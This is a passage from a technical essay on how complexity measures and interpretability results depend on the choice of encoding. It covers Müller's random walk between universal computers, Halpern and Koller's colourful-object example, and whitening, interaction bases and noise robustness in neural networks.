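Both quantities depend on the computer. If $U$ can imitate $V$ with a prefix of $n$ bits, then $K_U(s) \le K_V(s) + n$ for every string $s$, so the complexities on two universal computers never differ by more than some constant. For strings much longer than the constant, the choice of computer hardly matters. But the constant can be huge. Müller takes an ordinary universal computer $U_{\text{nice}}$ and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses, then defines a second computer $U_{\text{bad}}$. Given the program "0", $U_{\text{bad}}$ outputs $s$. Given a program that starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would.

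$U_{\text{bad}}$ is universal because it can imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit. The string has a complexity of about a million and a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on $U_{\text{nice}}$, but a complexity of 1 and a probability over 1/2 on $U_{\text{bad}}$. Both this construction and the alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof build the desired answer into the translation.

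### A random walk between computers

Müller's proposal starts from an asymmetry. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because the prefix has to contain $s$. If contrived computers are generally hard to imitate, we could measure how natural a computer is by how often others imitate it by chance.

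To do this, start with any universal computer and feed it random bits one at a time. After each bit, what remains is also a computer. If $U$ has read a 1, for example, the new computer does with any program $y$ what $U$ would do with $1y$. The walk moves only to universal computers, and when both bits lead to one, it chooses between them with equal probability. If the share of time spent at each computer settles down in the long run, that share is the computer's weight $\mu(U)$. These weights form the walk's stationary distribution, and the probability of a string, independent of any one computer, would be

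$$P(s) = \sum_U \mu(U)\,P_U(s).$$

A simplified walk moves between just the two computers above. From $U_{\text{bad}}$, a 0 leads to a computer that isn't universal, so the walk always goes to $U_{\text{nice}}$. From $U_{\text{nice}}$, it returns to $U_{\text{bad}}$ only if about a million bits come out exactly right, which has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, also roughly the weight of $U_{\text{bad}}$. The averaged probability of $s$ is then about $1.5 \times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the contrived computer makes almost no difference.

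### Why the walk never settles

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists when all universal computers are included. The proof uses an infinite sequence of computers, $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$. Each $M_i$ first reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like a fixed universal computer from then on, and otherwise it behaves like $M_{i+1}$. Every $M_i$ is universal because starting its input with $i$ zeros makes it behave like the fixed universal computer.

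The walk goes from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, which is 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. The chance that it follows the sequence forever is the product of these probabilities, about 0.289, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least that chance of never coming back. Since every universal computer can reach every other, a walk that starts at any of them also has some chance of never returning. The walk therefore eventually leaves each computer for good, and every long-run share is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

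### Smaller classes that do have weights

The walk can settle if we restrict it to a smaller class of computers. In Müller's example, we choose a short string $u$ as a reset word and a universal computer $U$ that can imitate every other computer using prefixes that don't contain $u$. We then alter every computer so that it restarts as $U$ whenever $u$ appears in its program. If $u$ has three bits, any three steps of the walk have at least a one-in-eight chance of causing a reset, so the walk keeps returning to $U$. The class is still infinite, but its universal members have positive weights that add up to 1.

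Such weights remove some of the arbitrariness. A single computer may make 10111 more probable than 01000 without good reason, but the two strings get equal probability if the weighted class also contains, for each of its computers, a version that swaps 0 and 1 in every output. Under some further conditions, a string's probability on the walk equals the weighted average of how often the computers output it, as intended.

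But the weights depend on $u$ and $U$, and we can choose these in a contrived way. Suppose we restart from $U_{\text{bad}}$, with 011 as the reset word. This is allowed whenever restarting from $U_{\text{nice}}$ would be, since an extra 1 at the front of a prefix can't create 011. The altered version of $U_{\text{bad}}$ then has at least 1/8 of the total weight. At least half the time, the next bit is 0, which makes the output $s$. So the million random bits get a probability of at least 1/16, even though the average was meant to give $U_{\text{bad}}$ little weight.

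Müller's general bound doesn't rule this out. It guarantees only that $U_{\text{bad}}$ has at most twice the weight of $U_{\text{nice}}$ in any class that has weights and contains both computers.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful". The paper also considers accepting only computers that can, with a short prefix, imitate a reference computer or be imitated by it. That would exclude $U_{\text{bad}}$ if the reference were $U_{\text{nice}}$, but we would have to choose the reference first.

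### Renaming the outputs

We might still hope that one class of computers stands out as the most natural. Müller's renaming argument shows why the walk can't identify one. Let $\sigma$ be a computable rule that rearranges all strings one to one, and apply it to the output of every computer in a class $\Phi$. If computer $C$ becomes $D$ after reading some bit, then the renamed $C$ becomes the renamed $D$ after the same bit. The walk on the renamed class $\sigma\circ\Phi$ therefore has exactly the same transition probabilities. If $\Phi$ has weights, so does $\sigma\circ\Phi$, and

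$$\mu(s \mid \Phi) = \mu(\sigma(s) \mid \sigma\circ\Phi).$$

For example, let $\sigma$ swap our million-bit string with the one-bit string "0" and leave every other string unchanged. In the renamed class, the million random bits are as probable as "0" was in the original. Someone who knew only how easily the computers in each class emulate one another could not tell which class was the sensible one.

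A class that contains all its renamed versions avoids this ambiguity, but then each string must have the same probability as every string that a renaming can turn it into. If there are infinitely many such strings, each must have probability zero. The same obstacle rules out a uniform distribution over scale factors, and Müller uses it in a second proof that the full set of universal computers has no weights.

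Müller interprets renaming as a change of data format. To define the complexity of a gas's state, someone has to write the state as a string, perhaps listing either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Two lossless formats differ by such a rule $\sigma$, and complexity can change with the format. Müller concludes that every attempt to make complexity fully independent of the computer will fail. The theorems cover only this construction, so the wider conclusion depends on the argument about formats. That argument is convincing as long as nothing outside the theory fixes what the strings mean. If everyone agrees that a string lists the pixels of a photograph from left to right, the strings can no longer be renamed arbitrarily.

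### Averaging over every machine and waiting for data

We could instead skip the walk and average over all universal machines with any positive weights we like. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied this for Solomonoff priors, which predict a sequence by assuming that a universal machine produced it from a random program. Young allows any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. Every such average is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and every Solomonoff prior is such an average, so averaging leaves us with the same set of priors to choose from. Even the prior of a machine as contrived as $U_{\text{bad}}$ is an average over all machines for some choice of weights.

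*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges a similar exchange, in which using a Solomonoff prior replaces an arbitrary choice of initial beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

For predictions, the choice often matters less as data accumulate. Sterkenburg (2026) states in *Solomonoff induction* that if a predictor has weight $w$ in a mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits, however long the sequence. A predictor with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore outperform the mixture by at most 10 bits. Different Solomonoff priors also almost surely converge on the same predictions.

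In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out two limits to this reassurance. First, after ten zeros, a prior based on a natural machine may predict another zero while one based on a "gruesome" machine predicts a one, and we can't use their eventual convergence to decide which to believe now. Second, nobody can compute these priors exactly, and any computable approximation must give zero probability to some computable sequence. If two approximations exclude different sequences, they might never converge, and more evidence could even drive them towards complete disagreement.

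Weighting re-encodings of a neural network is more problematic than using either kind of prior. Equivalent encodings give the same output for every input, so observing the network's behaviour cannot change the relative weights an investigator first gives them.

### The colourful object

Halpern and Koller ask how much a procedure for probabilistic inference can conclude if its answers must not depend on the description at all. Suppose we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most even distribution that fits what we know. With two possibilities, colourful and not colourful, the probability is 1/2.

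Now suppose we describe the object by whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, and count it as colourful if at least one is true. Seven of the eight combinations make it colourful, so the answer is 7/8, even though we have learned nothing new about the object. If it can have at most one of the three colours, there are four possibilities and the answer is 3/4.

Halpern and Koller use this example to show that the fault isn't limited to maximum entropy. Suppose some procedure gives "colourful" a probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, and gives the same answer under every legitimate translation. Translating "colourful" as "red" gives red a probability of $\alpha$, and blue and green each get $\alpha$ in the same way. Translating it as "red, blue or green" gives the three together a probability of $\alpha$. If an object can have only one colour, the three separate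 probabilities must add up to this total, so $3\alpha = \alpha$, which is impossible unless $\alpha$ is zero.

How far this generalises depends on how we define independence of the description. Their strongest condition, robustness, requires that conclusions stay the same when we add a statement linking the old vocabulary to a new one, such as "colourful means red, blue or green", as long as the statement implies nothing new about the old vocabulary alone. Under mild assumptions, a robust procedure can conclude almost nothing beyond what the known facts logically entail. If those facts imply only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the most the procedure can add is that the probability isn't exactly 0.2 or 0.6.

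Giving the same answer under every legitimate translation is a weaker condition. It has the same consequence when all known facts are certainties, but it allows some odd procedures when they are probabilities. One of these turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing to logic. Halpern and Koller claimed the full result in an early version of the work, under a weaker assumption about ignoring irrelevant information, but withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger showed that it was wrong. They did prove that no procedure can both give the same answer under every translation and assume by default that unrelated facts are independent. That excludes much ordinary reasoning, such as assuming that an object's colour is irrelevant to tomorrow's weather.

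### Invariance under chosen translations

One response is to accept that the choice of vocabulary carries information, because people tend to have words for the distinctions that matter. Halpern and Koller partly agree, but they describe two agents who have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, and who have not yet observed anything. It would be strange for these agents to hold different beliefs about the distance to a tree, and even stranger for them to swap beliefs if they swapped sensors.

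Their compromise is to require the same answer only under translations that someone has judged reasonable. For example, we might allow "colourful" to be translated as "red, blue or green", but not "red" as "sparrow". To build such a procedure, we choose a set of starting distributions for each vocabulary and update them all by standard rules as information comes in. The procedure gives the same answers under a translation exactly when the starting sets correspond under that translation.

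In the example of the colourful object, we could start by giving "colourful" a probability of 1/2 in the simple vocabulary. In the vocabulary with exactly one colour per object, the corresponding set contains every distribution in which the probabilities of red, blue and green add up to 1/2. "Colourful" then has a probability of 1/2 in both vocabularies, but we can say only that the probability of red is between 0 and 1/2.

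| Starting distributions | What the procedure can conclude | Translations that leave its answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All that exclude no possibility | almost nothing beyond logic | all legitimate ones |
| All in which separate subjects, such as colours and birds, are independent | independence between subjects | redescribing each subject separately; reordering the subjects |
| Only the uniform one | everything that maximum entropy does | those that split every possibility into equally many |

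### What carries over to neural networks

Halpern and Koller's theorems don't apply directly to re-encodings, because replacing "colourful" with three colours splits one possibility into several, while a re-encoding matches old states to new ones one to one. If we only rename a finite number of possibilities, maximum entropy gives the same answers. Duplicating neurons is the closest equivalent to splitting in a network. Theiss and colleagues allow it, but an invertible change of coordinates does not.

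With continuous quantities, though, even a one-to-one change of variable can alter the probabilities that an even weighting gives. If a scale factor $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance that $c$ is below 1 is 1/2, but if $c^2$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the chance that $c$ is below 1 is 1/4. An investigator who tries to weight rescalings evenly therefore has to choose whether to spread the weight evenly over $c$ or over $c^2$.

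The compromise carries over better than the theorems, because choosing a class of reasonable translations is much like choosing a symmetry group. Some informative quantities are nevertheless independent of the encoding, such as the effective rank of a query–key product.

Müller's random walk has no obvious counterpart in networks, because it relies on $U_{\text{bad}}$ being far harder to reach than to leave. If a matrix $A$ turns one encoding into another, $A^{-1}$ turns it back, and anyone who has either matrix can compute the other.

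The renaming argument comes closest to transferring directly. Suppose an attention head has one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$, and only their product, 4, affects the scores. We'll compare just three encodings $(q, k)$, namely $(1, 4)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 1)$. We might decide that natural encodings have small weights, and make each encoding's share of the average proportional to $2^{-(q^2+k^2)}$. Then $(2, 2)$ gets nearly the whole share, and the average query weight is 2.00. This is better than centring a range of scale factors on the downloaded weights, because the average is the same whichever of the three encodings someone downloads.

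Another investigator could use $2^{-((q/2)^2+(2k)^2)}$ instead. This rule favours $(4, 1)$ and gives an average query weight of 4.00. It is the old rule after a re-encoding that doubles the query weight and halves the key weight. Each rule gives an answer that doesn't depend on the starting point, but the function that the head computes provides no basis for choosing between them.

For any network, a rule that weights encodings using only facts that no re-encoding changes can't favour natural encodings over others in the same orbit. Any two encodings in an orbit differ by a re-encoding, so the rule must give them the same weight. It then amounts to the uniform average, which doesn't exist when the group of re-encodings is unbounded. To favour natural encodings, an investigator has to use something that re-encodings do change, such as the size of the network's weights, and justify that choice.

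### Whether contrived encodings matter in practice

A common reply is that contrived encodings exist only in theory. In an online discussion of whether any system can be described as optimising something, the commenter dxu argues that some encoding schemes are impossible for any physical system to implement. dxu expects virtually all the remaining schemes to give short descriptions to the same goals.

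The mathematics supports part of this. If a string needs a long description on $U$ but only a short one on $V$, then $U$ needs a long prefix to simulate $V$. A computer that made an astronomically complex string simple would therefore have to be astronomically complex itself, and nobody could build it. But $U_{\text{bad}}$ only has to store a million bits (125 kilobytes), less than many photographs, so this argument doesn't rule out building it.

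Contrived encodings of networks are just as practical to build. An invertible matrix for an attention head with 64 query numbers takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per entry. Karasan rotated the internal states of five language models, and Sutter and colleagues trained the maps that matched an algorithm to random networks.

Physical limits rule out the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, at least for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, far too many to store. But a penalty on Kolmogorov complexity might not rule out the table, because a short program could find which text produced a given hidden state by trying every text in turn. That program would take impossibly long to run, so a weighting meant to exclude it would also have to penalise running time.

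A more modest reply is that people can agree on a standard. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes this view of universal machines, arguing that once everyone agrees on a reference machine, they can still write programs in their favourite languages by supplying an interpreter, and that the specific choice matters little. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) looks for firmer support than agreement by studying whether different models of computation that might count as natural give strings the same relative complexity.

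A standard format would be useful for networks too. If everyone balanced their query and key matrices before ranking attention heads, two investigators would no longer remove different heads just because one had downloaded a rescaled copy. But a format with query matrices three times the size of the key matrices would make their results just as consistent and might produce a different ranking, so agreement alone doesn't make the ranking a fact about the network.

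The choice of format also matters more for networks than the choice of universal machine does for long strings. Changing the machine changes every string's complexity by at most a constant, which becomes negligible as strings get longer. Re-encoding a network, however, can change a gradient score without limit and can change the angle between two keys to almost any value.

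## Choosing one encoding from the network's own structure

Any agreed format would make two investigators' results comparable. A more ambitious idea is that each trained network has an encoding of its own, in which its internal states are easiest to explain. A rule for picking that encoding must lead to the same one from every equivalent starting point. This is easy to arrange, for example by requiring all variances to equal 1. To show that the rule has found something in the network, the chosen encoding must also have some property that the rule didn't build in.

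### Neurons as the preferred axes

The simplest candidate is the network's existing encoding, which has one axis for each neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Network Dissection* on the early image network AlexNet, in a version trained to recognise places. They studied a layer of 256 units, each of which produces a map of where in the image it responds.

For each unit, they marked the places where its response was in the top 0.5% across a large set of images in which people had already outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its marked area and the concept's outlined area exceeded 4% of the two areas combined. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

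Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer and scored it again. The score, which counts the concepts that have a detector, fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. If recognisable concepts lay along most directions, as earlier research had suggested, the rotation would have replaced some concepts with others and left the score about the same.

The rotation $Q$ doesn't change the network's output, because the rest of the network can start by undoing it. If $f$ is the network up to this layer and $g$ is the rest, the rotated version computes $g(Q^\top Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$.

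AlexNet uses ReLU, so the exact re-encodings of this layer only reorder its units or rescale them by positive numbers. Neither changes the score, because a unit's top 0.5% of responses stay in the same places when all its responses triple. So the score is a proper invariant for these units. A rotation is not one of these re-encodings, and the rotated network needs an extra matrix multiplication that AlexNet doesn't have. Rotated axes could have scored higher than the neuron axes, so the result is good evidence that the neuron axes are special in this layer. But it shows only that they score higher than random axes for concepts that people had thought to outline.

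Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network would work equally well with other axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and rotated one layer's numbers before the nonlinear function, which changes what the network computes. They then froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The next layer could undo the rotation in a purely linear network, but here the error rose sharply, and more so for deeper layers. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the network did about as badly as when those layers had random weights. The network's performance therefore depends on which directions go through the nonlinear function.

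Separate training runs don't produce the same directions, though. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched each neuron in one with a neuron in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest total agreement. The agreement hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, agreement was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

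This result also weakens some of the evidence that separately trained networks are close to re-encodings of each other. Theus and colleagues had found that error rises little along the straight line between the weights of two matched transformers. In image networks, Brown and colleagues found that the rise shrinks with width even without matching the neurons, and that averaging a trained network with a random one also does less harm in wider networks. A small rise may therefore show that wide networks tolerate noise rather than that their neurons correspond. Brown and colleagues didn't test the transformers that Theus and colleagues used.

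If researchers copy the first two blocks of one network into another and freeze them before training the rest, the later neurons of the two networks match much better. This is an easy way to make networks comparable, but the common axes come from the researcher's decision to copy. Networks trained without this step each develop their own axes, which the task doesn't determine.

### Axes favoured by the optimiser

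In a transformer's residual stream, no nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the coordinates should have no special role. In trained models, however, a handful of coordinates develop different statistics from the rest (*Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding, and tentatively attributed the difference to the training algorithm Adam, which scales the update to each coordinate separately.

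*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains why Adam might favor particular coordinates with a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it, then rotate back. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$. Plain gradient descent steps along $(3, 4)$. After a rotation that turns the gradient into $(5, 0)$, it steps along $(5, 0)$, which becomes $(3, 4)$ again when we rotate back. Adam divides each entry by its recent typical size, so on the first step every nonzero entry becomes 1 or −1. Its step is along $(1, 1)$ in the original coordinates and $(1, 0)$ in the rotated ones. The rotated step becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ when we rotate back, so the two runs differ from the first step.

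Diego Caples, who co-wrote that follow-up, adds that plain gradient descent doesn't disfavor features that line up with the coordinates, but a network is extremely unlikely to start with such features because there are so many other directions. Caples doesn't know how Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate makes features line up with the coordinates.

These axes are a real property of the trained network, but they depend on the coordinates in which the engineers ran Adam. If the engineers had rotated the stream before training, the special axes would have been different directions. An investigator can't assume that a downloaded file still uses the training coordinates, because compression software may have rotated the model since. The investigator would have to search for the rotation that makes the coordinates' statistics most uneven. If there is a single best rotation, this search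 finds the same axes from any rotated copy, apart from their order and signs.

### Making separable concepts orthogonal

A less demanding aim is to choose angles and leave the axes open. Park, Choe and Veitch tried this for the last layer of language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). As in the networks that Roeder and colleagues studied, the score for a token $y$ after a text $x$ is a dot product, $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, of the final activations and the token's output weights. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the available changes as

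$$g(y) = A\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\big), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x),$$

for any invertible $A$ and any fixed list $\bar\gamma$. The new score, $\ell(x)^\top g(y)$, equals the old one minus $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$. This last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They want an $A$ that puts such concepts at right angles. The essay *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language* gives the formula they use:

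$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

where the mean and covariance run over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this whitening, because the new coordinates all have variance 1 and no correlation. For two directions $v$ and $w$ among the output weights, the dot product after whitening is $v^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}w$, which is the causal inner product.

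To see how a covariance could produce right angles, let the columns of a square matrix $D$ be the concept directions. Suppose each token's weights mix them in amounts that are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and have variance 1. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = DD^\top$, and

$$D^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}D = I,$$

so the concepts are at right angles and have length 1. For example, take fur and whiskers in the encoding that put their directions 45 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Here

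$$DD^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (DD^\top)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the inner product of the two directions is zero. The method has recovered the right angle from the other encoding.

An inner product computed from the inverse covariance of $\gamma$ gives the same values in any encoding, because replacing $\gamma$ with $B\gamma$ changes the inverse covariance in a way that cancels $B$. This is compatible with the proof by Yao and colleagues that no useful inner product stays fixed under all re-encodings of an attention head's queries. They considered a single fixed rule, whereas an investigator recalculates this inner product from each encoding's numbers. But it determines the encoding only up to rotation, so it doesn't determine which directions are features.

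The right angle in the example also depends on fur and whiskers being uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.6, whitening puts their directions about 127 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.6). This angle is the same in every encoding, but it is wrong because the two concepts can still vary separately.

### Right angles in random data

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), dispute conclusions from work that extends this geometric method to categories and hierarchies, such as animals and kinds of animal. That work reported that certain concept directions are orthogonal and that the members of a category form polytopes, shapes that generalize triangles and pyramids to higher dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and they obtained similar results from random data.

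Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within one degree of a right angle. Whitening can bring them even closer. The identity $D^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}D = I$ holds for any invertible $D$, so 4,096 random directions become exactly orthogonal if we whiten them with their own $DD^\top$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has too many directions for all of them to be orthogonal, but if the whitened tokens all have the same length, the root mean square cosine between two of them has to be about 0.015, whatever the tokens mean.

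A right angle is therefore weak evidence unless the same steps give a different result for random or meaningless concepts. This applies, for example, to *When Language Representations Interact*, which studied 28 language pairs in three models and found language concepts largely separable under this inner product.

The objection doesn't affect the algebra of re-encodings, and separability can be tested without angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* describes causal selectivity, which means that adding the direction for one attribute to $\ell(x)$ leaves the probabilities for another attribute unchanged. Like other steering tests, a test for this gives the same result in every encoding, and whitening doesn't guarantee causal selectivity.

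### The atomic inner product

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to internal layers in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. Re-encoding a layer can change the ordinary angles between its directions, so they look for basic units, called atoms, such that every activation is a combination of a few of them. They then define an inner product by assuming that all atoms are at right angles to each other and have the same length. Up to a constant, the inner product of $v$ and $w$ must then be $v^\top S w$ with $S = (DD^\top)^{-1}$, where the columns of $D$ are the atoms.

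Atoms can differ in how often they occur or how strongly they affect the output, and these differences could be a reason to give them different lengths. The argument given for equal lengths is that the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary. But arbitrary numbering doesn't rule out other differences between atoms, just as people in a room have different heights whatever order we number them in.

Atoms can all be exactly orthogonal only if there are no more of them than dimensions. Hu and colleagues want far more, and for one model they use about 221,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. They acknowledge that $D^\top S D$ is then only a projection and can't be the identity, so they settle for approximately orthogonal atoms.

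Nobody knows the atoms in advance, so the comparison with ordinary angles uses an estimate of $S$, the inverse of the average of $kk^\top$ over 100,000 activations $k$. This is whitening again, without subtracting the mean. The estimate matches $(DD^\top)^{-1}$ up to a constant factor only if the amounts of different atoms are uncorrelated and equally large on average.

As evidence for the new inner product, Hu and colleagues measured angles between the activations for 128 randomly chosen entities, such as people and places. Ordinary angles were consistently shifted away from 90 degrees, apparently because all the activations share a common direction. Under the atomic inner product, the angles centred close to 90 degrees in all three models shown. Much of this result follows from whitening itself. After whitening in $H$ dimensions, the average squared length of an activation is $H$, while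 the average dot product between two independent activations can't exceed 1. With thousands of dimensions, most angles must therefore be close to 90 degrees if the entities resemble the texts used for whitening. The most similar pairs were still related in meaning, which is more informative because whitening doesn't ensure it.

They also score sets of atoms for "stability". If at most $K$ atoms are active at once, and the cosine between any two atoms is below $1/(2K-1)$, then no other combination of $K$ or fewer atoms can produce the same activation. Real sets rarely meet this condition for every pair, so the score is roughly the largest share of pairs and activations for which it holds. Their own type of sparse autoencoder scored above 98% in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it also reconstructed the activations best.

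The score is much higher when fewer atoms are active. One standard type of autoencoder, which uses a fixed number of atoms for each activation, scored 39% with 50 active atoms and 85% with 20, on the same model. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 37% and 78%, so the learned directions added little to the score. A high score also doesn't guarantee uniqueness. With 221,000 atoms there are about 24 billion pairs, and a score of 99.8% leaves roughly 50 million of them over the limit.

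Hu and colleagues found a correlation that their definitions don't guarantee. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, more stable sets had atoms whose examples more often shared a single meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.71. However, using fewer atoms at once might explain both the stability and the shared meaning. The atoms may also depend on the encoding, even though the inner product doesn't. The autoencoders were trained to minimise ordinary squared error, and stretching the activations changes that error.

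### A basis from the interactions between layers

Whitening uses only how activations vary. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* also uses how they affect the network's output, and this extra information is enough to fix the axes. For a layer with activations $h$, its interaction basis comes from two matrices:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x hh^\top, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J^\top J,$$

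where the sums run over $n$ inputs and $J$ is the table of rates at which each output changes with each activation. The method first whitens the activations using $G$. It then rotates them until $M$ becomes diagonal, so that each axis has its own separate effect on the outputs, on average. Directions along which the activations never vary, or which have no effect on the output, drop out.

A re-encoding $h \mapsto Ah$ turns $G$ into $AGA^\top$ and $M$ into $A^{-\top}MA^{-1}$, so $GM$ becomes $A(GM)A^{-1}$. The eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector $v$ becomes $Av$. The axes therefore transform with the encoding, and every linear re-encoding leads to the same basis. Only the signs of the axes remain free, unless two eigenvalues are equal, in which case any rotation of their two axes works equally well. If two eigenvalues are merely close, a slightly different set of inputs can rotate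 their axes by a large angle.

The fur and whiskers example shows what sort of axes to expect. Let the two be uncorrelated with mean square 1, so that $G$ is the identity, and let the network's only output be $2h_1 - h_2$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The basis keeps one axis, which measures $2h_1 - h_2$, and drops the other. In the encoding that adds whiskers to fur, the eigenvalues are again 5 and 0, and the axis measures $2h_1 - 3h_2$, which is the same quantity. An investigator looking for a fur axis won't get one, because the output never depends on fur alone. The rule favours distinctions that the network uses, and those needn't be the ones that people have words for.

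The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats activations and gradients as statistically independent, treats layers separately, and allows at most one axis per dimension. In a linear network, a local version of the basis provably makes each axis affect only one axis in the next layer. Whether anything similar happens in a nonlinear network is an empirical question.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the local version, which uses effects on the next layer instead of the final output. The paper compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only how activations vary.

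The method did best on small classifiers of ten kinds of photograph. In every layer of all five networks, it needed fewer connections between axes to preserve accuracy. It also put the distinction between animals and vehicles almost entirely on one axis, whereas PCA spread it over several. In the last layer, that axis alone separated the two groups nearly as well as the full network (0.932 against 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When the researchers set the axis to the average value for the correct group, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that later layers use the axis to distinguish the groups, although an increase is unsurprising when the correction uses the right answer. The rule for choosing axes does not refer to animals or vehicles, so this is the sort of evidence needed to prefer one encoding over others.

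The new basis had mixed results on five small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves, and a clean axis should track a single frequency. The new basis and PCA found equal or nearly equal numbers of clean axes in four of the networks, but in the fifth the new basis found 13 and PCA found 5. The new basis also kept fewer irrelevant directions in the middle layer, with 3 across the five networks compared with about 14 for PCA.

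The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four axes tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA gave much the same result. The other axes the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that description didn't fit the texts that activated it moderately. With either method, removing 80% to 95% of the connections raised the loss by less than 0.1, though slightly more could be removed in the new basis. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

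The basis is well defined for GPT-2, so representation dependence doesn't explain the failure. The method may fail because language models have more features than dimensions, which the researchers mention as the alternative to their own assumption. In that case, no basis with one axis per dimension could contain all the features. This is one reason many researchers instead look for sparse combinations of directions from a longer list.

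### Resistance to noise

Robustness is another reason to prefer an encoding, similar to Wentworth's suggestion of rejecting encodings that a small change in the weights would disrupt. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the consequences of robustness for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, and many pairs of matrices fit the training data equally well.

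In one example, the network received a random list of numbers for each item and had to place the items in a tree that grouped them by their properties. Some solutions had almost arbitrary hidden activations, and the similarities between items didn't reflect the tree. When Braun and colleagues moved at random through such solutions for two different tasks, the similarity between the hidden layers, by a standard measure, was sometimes significant and sometimes not. The hidden activations of networks for different tasks could also be predicted well from each other. In this setting, neither measure reliably shows whether two networks compute the same function.

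Noise in the weights helps to choose between solutions that have the same product $W_2W_1$. Take a single hidden unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product is 4, and an input of 1. Small errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the weights change the output by about $w_2e_1 + w_1e_2$. If the two errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the output error is about $\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is lowest when the weights are equal. Noise in the input doesn't help, because an input of $x + e$ changes the output by $W_2W_1e$, which is the same for every solution with that product.

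This is a reason to favour small, balanced weights, but the result depends on the kind of noise. The table shows the variance of the output error in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Equal noise on both | Four times as much noise on $w_1$ | Noise proportional to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 4)$ | 17 | 257 | 32 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 8 | 68 | 32 |
| $(4, 1)$ | 17 | 32 | 32 |

With more noise on the first weight, $(4, 1)$ is the most robust choice. If the noise is proportional to each weight's size, as it roughly is when ordinary floating-point numbers are rounded, no rescaling is better than another. We therefore need to know what kind of noise the network faces before we can justify an encoding by its robustness.

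For a whole layer with enough hidden units, the smallest weights that produce a given product $W = W_2W_1$ satisfy

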